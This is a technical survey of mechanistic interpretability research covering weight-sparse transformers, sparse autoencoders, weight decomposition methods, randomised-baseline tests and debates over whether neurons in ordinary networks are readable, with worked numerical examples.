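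Part of the explanation is the rescaling step in a transformer. Turning off most of the nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the last rescaling then magnifies whatever remains. A few nodes that each contributed slightly to the right answer can therefore appear to determine it. When Drori prevented this by keeping the original scale, the circuits became much larger. They also handled new cases better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

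Drori attributes these problems to the circuit search and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is a good idea. The experiments also set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, Drori suspects, less faithful ones. One reader suggested a stricter test, in which a correct circuit should keep working when a random or adversarially chosen set of the other nodes is switched off. The search then couldn't rely on a particular combination of ablations whose effects cancel.

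These results cast more doubt on the figure of 16, an average over 20 tasks, than on the circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand. They checked those circuits by changing individual activations, and the bracket circuit predicted mistakes in the complete model. The average has no such support, and finding out how much smaller the circuits are would require repeating the comparison with a more faithful search.

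### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Shah's guess of 100 times was at the low end of this range, although it also included the work of understanding the model.

Better software could reduce the extra computing time that sparse networks need, but probably not eliminate it. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply by many zeros or use slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Even specialised hardware would need extra space for the wiring that delivers each scattered weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match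 the most capable ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues have also not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. GPT-3 had thousands of times as many in 2020. Making a model sparser without changing its size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to interpret and more capable, so there is some room for improvement. But even in small models, the circuits for harder tasks contain nodes that do several jobs. The researchers say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit this approach.

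They therefore tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it. Bridges before each attention and MLP layer translate activations from one model into the other. They trained the bridges to translate accurately. They also trained mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to produce the same predictions as the ordinary model alone.

If this works, a researcher can find a readable signal in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues did this with the signal for quotation mark type. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the signal to indicate a single one. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed the signal for whether a line of code should end with a colon, which had a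 weaker effect in the expected direction.

Both tests used models with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The translated change might also have switched on an unused pathway, like the one Makelov and colleagues described. Still, bridges offer a way to use sparse training that takes less compute, because a developer could train a sparse counterpart only on cases that matter for safety, such as ones involving deception, without trying to reproduce everything the ordinary model can do.

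### Can anyone explain a single weight?

If weight-sparse models are easier to understand in general, and not only on 20 chosen tasks, we should be able to explain their individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with an automatic method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They showed those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They kept the best rule for each weight and tested it on new text.

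A good rule applies where the weight matters and nowhere else. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, so those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10% = 90%, which is 80%. A weight passes if its score is at least 75% and its rule applies to at most half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

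| Model | Type | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Weight-sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model from Drori | Weight-sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model with the same architecture | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Ordinary | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one's share of explainable weights is more than six times the ordinary one's. On the text used to write the rules, 13.2% of the ordinary story model's weights had seemed explainable, but most of those rules failed on new text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test.

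These percentages depend on the method. Replacing the language model that wrote the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules could mention nearby words but not meanings or long-range structure, so some weights that failed may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that this doesn't explain what the weight computes.

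They also point out that most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation, so the great majority of its parameters are interpretable. This is true but makes the model sound better understood than it is. If 99% of the weights are zero and people can explain 15% of the rest, fewer than 1% of all weights lack an explanation. But everything the model learned is in the 1% that are nonzero, and 85% of those are still unexplained.

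Ordinary models may still be understandable despite their low scores. Each computation uses so many weights that few individual weights have a large effect, so testing single weights will miss most of what the model computes. Other units may work better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Other researchers split the trained weights into new components.

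### Few connections or separate modules?

Sparsity is about how many connections a network has and modularity is about where they go, though the two are easy to confuse because removing connections is one way to separate parts. Suppose two layers of 2,000 neurons each are split into two sealed blocks, and each neuron in the second layer reads from all 1,000 first-layer neurons in its block. Clusterability is then 1, the maximum, but there are still 2 million weights to understand. If each neuron instead reads from only 4 neurons scattered across the whole first layer, there are just 8,000 weights, and a person can list the inputs to any neuron, even though clusterability for the same two blocks is about 0.5, no better than chance.

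So far, the evidence favours sparsity over modularity as a way to make networks easier to understand. The clustered networks had smaller circuits but were no more specialised, and three cleanly separated modules worked together on every sum. In the digit networks, a penalty that ignored position produced most of the improvement. The circuits that people have traced one connection at a time come mainly from weight-sparse transformers, which were not designed to have modules. Even the tidy circuit for closing strings has 32 edges that lead to other parts of the network. However, these studies used different tasks and measures, and none of them compared strong modularity with strong sparsity in the same large model.

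Modularity could also make a sparse network easier to understand. If each neuron takes input from 4 others, tracing one neuron's inputs back through six layers can lead to 4⁶ = 4,096 neurons. Each step is easy to follow, but the trace soon covers much of the network. Boundaries between modules would show a reader where to stop. In the string circuit, the chosen task limited the search instead, which only helps people who already know which behaviour they want to explain. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts.

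Setting weights to zero is only one way to get few connections. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections to one another. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encourages only the first. Weight sparsity guarantees the second if you treat the model's own neurons and channels as the features, while other methods try to achieve it by choosing features in an existing model. Gao considers it a downside that his team's approach requires training a new model, but he accepts this because the resulting circuits are so clean.

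## Can an ordinary network be taken apart after training?

At least one ordinary network can be taken apart after training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. They then worked out how it computed the answers. The network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right.

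The network treats numbers as angles. A full turn of the clock hand brings it back to where it started, so adding angles gives the same answer as adding hours. The network first converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. Its attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using standard trigonometric identities. It then scores every candidate answer c by adding up cosines for several values of w:

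score(c) = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

(In the real network, each cosine also has its own multiplier.) For the right answer, the angle in every term is a whole number of turns, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

For example, on a clock with five hours, let a = 3, b = 4 and w = 2π/5. The sum a + b is 7, which is 2 on this clock.

| Candidate answer c | a + b − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
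| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| **2** | **5** | **1.00** |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

With 113 hours, a single value of w would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. The network uses five values of w. Different wrong answers come close to the top score for each value, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

### Checking an explanation that no single neuron fits

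No neuron in this network adds two numbers, but 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula that involves only one value of w. To test their explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values the formulas predicted. Accuracy stayed the same, and the loss rose by only 3%. This comes close to the standard Jonas and Kording set for understanding part of a chip, which is a description good enough to replace the part.

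They also found that removing any one of the five values of w made the predictions much worse. When they kept those five and removed everything else from the output, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse. Ten directions in the space of neuron activations carry the sines and cosines to the output. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (ln 113 ≈ 4.73).

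The network is a weaker example of understanding without parts than it first seems, because its neurons mostly sort into five groups, one for each value of w. The group for w = 14 × 2π/113, for example, has 44 neurons. But every answer depends on all five groups, much as every answer depended on all three modules in the network that Liu and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic.

The explanation also revealed learning that testing the network's answers would have missed. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 rounds of training. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed the clock method but still did poorly on new sums. Its performance improved suddenly only after that, as training removed what it had memorised.

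Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models will need automated methods. Another network trained on the same task may also work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

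### Rewriting activations as features

For a language model, nobody has a list of the right features to look for. Some researchers think its neurons need no untangling, but the most popular approach has been to train a sparse autoencoder to find features automatically. Its encoder turns the model's activations x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction for each active feature, multiplied by its strength, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training minimises as the average of

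‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much sparsity matters.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. With one feature for each neuron, the autoencoder can reproduce them exactly at a penalty of 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. If its dictionary includes a feature in the direction of (3, 4), it can use that feature alone at strength 5, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that the activations often take. The dictionary can hold many more directions than there are neurons. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features to describe a vector of 2,304 numbers.

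A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a few active features, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. Both methods add a second, more readable network but leave the original network's weights unexplained.

### Do the features help anyone do anything?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared detectors that used the autoencoders' features with a simple alternative called a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because a detector that relies on a few real concepts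 should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar new ones, and 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from different sources. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, and they also handled similar new prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the prompts from different sources. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

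Some of the information was missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the different prompts. The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, namely that only the harmless examples included questions. Even so, they lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, citing other disappointing results as well as their own.

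Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this experiment didn't test whether the features were a good decomposition. Even if an autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than a probe. His objection is reasonable, because "harmful intent" may not be one of the model's own concepts, or a simple combination of them. But the missing information is a flaw in the autoencoder whatever the task. Marks also agreed that anyone hoping for a complete and accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed. He had hoped for less, and saw the method as an elaborate way of sorting activations into clusters.

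*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader comparison, had a similar result. It found that combining detectors based on autoencoders with simpler ones gave no consistent gain over combining the simpler ones alone. Simple methods could also find flaws in data.

To find the reason, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and number of active features. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the true features.

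When autoencoders were trained on real language models with some of their own parameters held at or near random starting values, they did almost as well on standard tests as fully trained autoencoders.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether short descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
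| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" covers a wide range, though. In the version that best reproduced activations, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Training could therefore determine up to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the direction's squared length, enough to point it noticeably towards something real. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. So training does find something that random directions lack, but the usual tests measure it poorly. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

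### Splitting the weights

A model computes with its weights, so another group of researchers tries to split those. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) credits the idea to Braun and colleagues, who proposed it the same year. The aim is to write a model's weights as a sum of components that meet three conditions:

- **Faithful.** The components add up to the original weights, and the ones an input doesn't need can be removed without changing the output.
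- **Few per input.** The model needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simple.** Each component does as little as possible.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x and y, and its outputs are 3x + y and x + 3y. All four weights are in use, so the layer seems to have no parts. But its weights are also a sum of two components:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3x + y | x + 3y |
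| Component 1 | 2x + 2y | 2x + 2y |
| Component 2 | x − y | −x + y |

If x and y are both 1, component 2 contributes nothing, and component 1 alone gives the correct outputs, 4 and 4. If x is 1 and y is −1, component 1 contributes nothing, and component 2 gives 2 and −2. A layer that receives only these two inputs needs only one component at a time, even though it uses every weight for both. This split resembles the use of rotated subspaces to find separate computations in shared neurons.

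Each component here has rank one, meaning it computes a single weighted sum of the inputs and passes it to the outputs in fixed proportions. The stochastic method builds its components from such rank-one pieces because storing each component as a full-size copy of the model's weights would take too much memory. A second network predicts how important each piece is on each token. The method tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted to be unimportant and checking whether the output changes.

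It has to try many combinations because two pieces can cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone would.

### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the idea to a whole language model, although a very small one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the attention and MLP weights of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Besides random removals, the team used an adversary, which searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This search is much like the stricter test that a reader had suggested for Drori's sparse circuits, but it is built into the training.

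The method could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2%, for each token. Many pieces had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, one piece responded to the word "it" and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

The method also found a computation that crosses the boundaries between attention heads. Researchers usually look for a single "previous token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. This model had an obvious candidate, but the two pieces mainly responsible for the behaviour were spread over several heads in the layer, so dividing the layer by head would have split the mechanism into fragments. Removing one of these two pieces greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect.

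The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The last column below shows how far into training the original model was when it predicted text as well as the pieces do.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
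| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

In the last row, the probability given to the correct next token is typically about a quarter lower than in the original model (e^−0.31 ≈ 0.73). Bushnaq and colleagues cite a comparable figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the models are so different, but the new method replaced every layer.

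The adversary exposed a larger weakness. Its removals moved the model's predictions away from the original ones by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 25 after 160 steps, on a scale where 0 means no change. Some removals that should have been harmless therefore destroyed the model's behaviour. The model never runs with those pieces removed, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to an adversary may not be desirable. But anyone trying to rule out a dangerous mechanism can't yet ignore the pieces that the method classifies as unimportant.

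The approach also depends on a kind of modularity, since Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They write that networks without distinct parts "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token. The two pieces that look back at recent tokens come close to this case, since the model needs each of them on at least 96% of tokens.

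As a first test of whether the pieces are useful, the team edited some by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions. These edits are stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers had to say in advance what the edits would do.

### Splitting larger models with less data

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published a cheaper method in August 2026. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices,

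W ≈ AB,

in which most of the entries of A and B are zero. Between A and B is a row of new units. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a person can list its connections. An ordinary rank-one piece of a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs could have 3,840 connections. The method needs no second network. It chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of the model's own activations.

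Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split. Their replacements were as accurate as those of transcoders and a modified version of Goodfire's method, and used less than 1% as much data. The circuits also had fewer connections, as one would partly expect from a method designed to limit them, so this doesn't show that the units are closer to the model's real mechanisms.

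Replacing a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model leaves nearly all of the model unexplained. In the most complete test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors added up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. When the researchers trained the nonzero entries further, without adding connections, the loss fell to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the modified GPT-2 Small.

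This could make it possible to produce sparse models with far less compute, and without the bridges that Gao and colleagues used to link an ordinary model to a sparse one. But the extra training that repaired the errors also changed the computation, so the sparse model derived from GPT-2 may have different circuits from GPT-2 itself. Yan and colleagues also found that some of their units interact, and they warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

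### Do the parts belong to the network or to the method?

All these methods produce a list of parts for almost any network, so it is hard to know whether the parts existed before the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a cautionary neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test that noise passes 5% of the time.

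In AI research, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has never learned anything. The paper lists studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits all gave plausible explanations of such networks. Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough to prevent this, because a random network still carries information about its input. A film review that contains "dreadful" produces different activations from one that contains "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference even though the network has computed nothing about opinions.

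The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1).

If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was favourable did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The test can also support a finding. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places did clearly better on the last trained layers than on random ones, so training had added something to those layers.

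Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can pass it. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves every answer correct, so A looks like the whole circuit, but switching off A instead makes B look like the whole circuit. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally small. However, setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units are connected to it. The paper therefore recommends that researchers try more varied interventions, state how uncertain they are, and report all the explanations that still fit.

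Some evidence on this point favours Goodfire's method. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces it could divide the weights into, from half to four times the original amount, and the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, when they gave transcoders a larger dictionary, the transcoders used nearly all of it, splitting broad features into narrower ones. The model therefore seems to determine the number of pieces, although two runs could find the same number and still divide the weights differently.

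The best split also depends on the inputs. In the layer with outputs 3x + y and x + 3y, it had one component for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference, because x and y were always equal or opposite. If the layer had the same weights but only one input was ever nonzero at a time, one component for x and another for y would be better. A list of parts therefore depends on both the network and the text that researchers used to find them. Someone who wants to know how the model will behave on very different text has to check whether the same division still works there.

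## Are the neurons of ordinary networks readable as they are?

Sparse autoencoders and methods that split a model's weights both replace the network's own neurons with new units, which takes work and introduces errors. Researchers accept these drawbacks because they decided some years ago that the neurons were mostly unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped establish that view, published an essay arguing that it was mistaken.

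### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it would be very convenient if each neuron matched one feature of the input. An ideal image classifier might have one neuron for the colour red and another for left-facing curves. Real networks seemed to fall well short. A well-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret.

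The neurons of language models looked no more readable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In a project he had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

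Superposition offered a discouraging explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features. If a network puts such features in the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, many other groupings would have worked as well, and knowing one of the features a neuron represents gives no clue to the others. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that, in practice, researchers can't easily combine a neuron with others into a meaningful circuit when its best description is a long list of unrelated concepts. They first have to transform the network's activations into something more readable.

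### A second look at the old evidence

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread both of the best-known examples from InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he concluded that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The other example was a circuit that Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Suppose a car slightly excites three dog neurons, while any real dog excites only one of them. A later neuron that fires only when all three are active would detect cars, although no single dog neuron stands for a car. Cammarata now reports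 that nothing in the network reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

This removes the example that introduced superposition, but superposition could still occur elsewhere. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It concluded that early layers use superposition, representing many features through combinations of a few neurons. The middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single, more abstract feature.

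Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on an architecture that made the later layers overflow and on weak tools that made them look even messier.

He also tested the superposition hypothesis directly by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures. Instead, they had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. These results went against the hypothesis. Still, whether a neuron is easy to interpret is a judgement, and naming the object in a photograph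 is a much narrower task than a language model's.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new jobs during training that are closely related to ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These jobs might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it develop would show how each led to the next.

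A determined reader can find a link between almost any two things, so a link found afterwards is weak evidence for this idea. The idea would be more convincing if people who knew some of a neuron's jobs could predict the rest. That should be possible if neurons acquire jobs related to the ones they already have, but not if the mixtures are arbitrary.

### What counts as one job?

Cammarata bases his estimate for language models on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

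A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range. In many recent models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a simple function, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two sides can do different things. If a neuron is positive for French text and negative for football scores, counting by poles gives two units with one job each, while an older study might have recorded one neuron with two unrelated jobs. Because of this difference in counting, and because models and tools have changed since 2023, the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

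The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. These samples were fairly small, and he regards every such score as a rough guide.

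*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 paper, found that even the neurons most closely tied to a particular concept consistently respond to other concepts too. However, different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. A neuron can therefore seem to respond to only one concept if a researcher studies just its strongest activations, even though its full range of activations would show several.

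### Can a description predict a neuron?

The most systematic evidence is from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* is a companion to the essay Cammarata co-wrote. They studied one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They began by checking whether weak activations matter. Each time the model ran, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are strong on different tokens. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% of its range and, for negative activations, the bottom 3%. It therefore seems reasonable to concentrate on strong activations, although the weak ones together still affect the loss.

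To work out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues looked beyond the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into modes, so that activations in the same mode play a similar part in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode. The two words share an ending, so the two modes could generously be counted as one job, but the question is less important once we know how much each mode matters. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

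AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which the neuron fired from random text. But random text is an easy comparison, because few random passages have anything to do with Colorado, and a description as vague as "American places" might do nearly as well as the right one.

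An accuracy of 95% can also mean less than it seems to when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose that it fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of both kinds. Among 100,000 passages, the judge correctly picks out 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires. It also wrongly picks out 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. Its predictions that the neuron will fire are then right in

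95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

of cases. A judge that made all its mistakes by missing real activations would do far better, so the overall accuracy isn't enough to tell how useful a description is for monitoring a model.

In one of two more demanding tests, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these simulated values for the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation does 10 units of damage and 8 are repairable, the simulation repairs about 5.8. This test resembles Jonas and Kording's standard for understanding a part. But it replaces only one neuron at a time, and errors may add up when descriptions replace many neurons at once, as they did when Yan and colleagues replaced all the matrices in GPT-2.

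In the other test, new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised known examples would probably not make this possible, so the result is good evidence that the agents had found what drives the neurons' strongest activations.

### What neurons write

A neuron may seem hard to interpret only because researchers describe it by its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what each neuron contributes to the output. A neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so its inputs can change only the size and sign of what it adds. A tool called the J-lens expresses the vector in words.

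One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that a reader can usually say what a neuron is adding on a given occasion. But the figure is a share of occasions, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

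They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Training seems to have produced a fairly consistent code that works somewhat like an interface, though nobody specified one. This should help people combine what they know about the parts, because someone who has learned what a vector means at one layer doesn't have to learn it again at the next.

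Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Reusing neurons across facts would let a model store far more facts than it has neurons, without any neuron having to represent a mix of unrelated concepts, because there are far more possible combinations of neurons than neurons. A model organised like this has no module for any particular fact, so removing neurons one at a time would reveal little, but each neuron's contribution to the fact would still be readable.

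### Larger models use more neurons at once

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token to stay within that limit.

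Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared in every family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
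|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from the limit being stricter for larger models. They predict text better, so their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, the permitted rises are 0.087 and 0.058.

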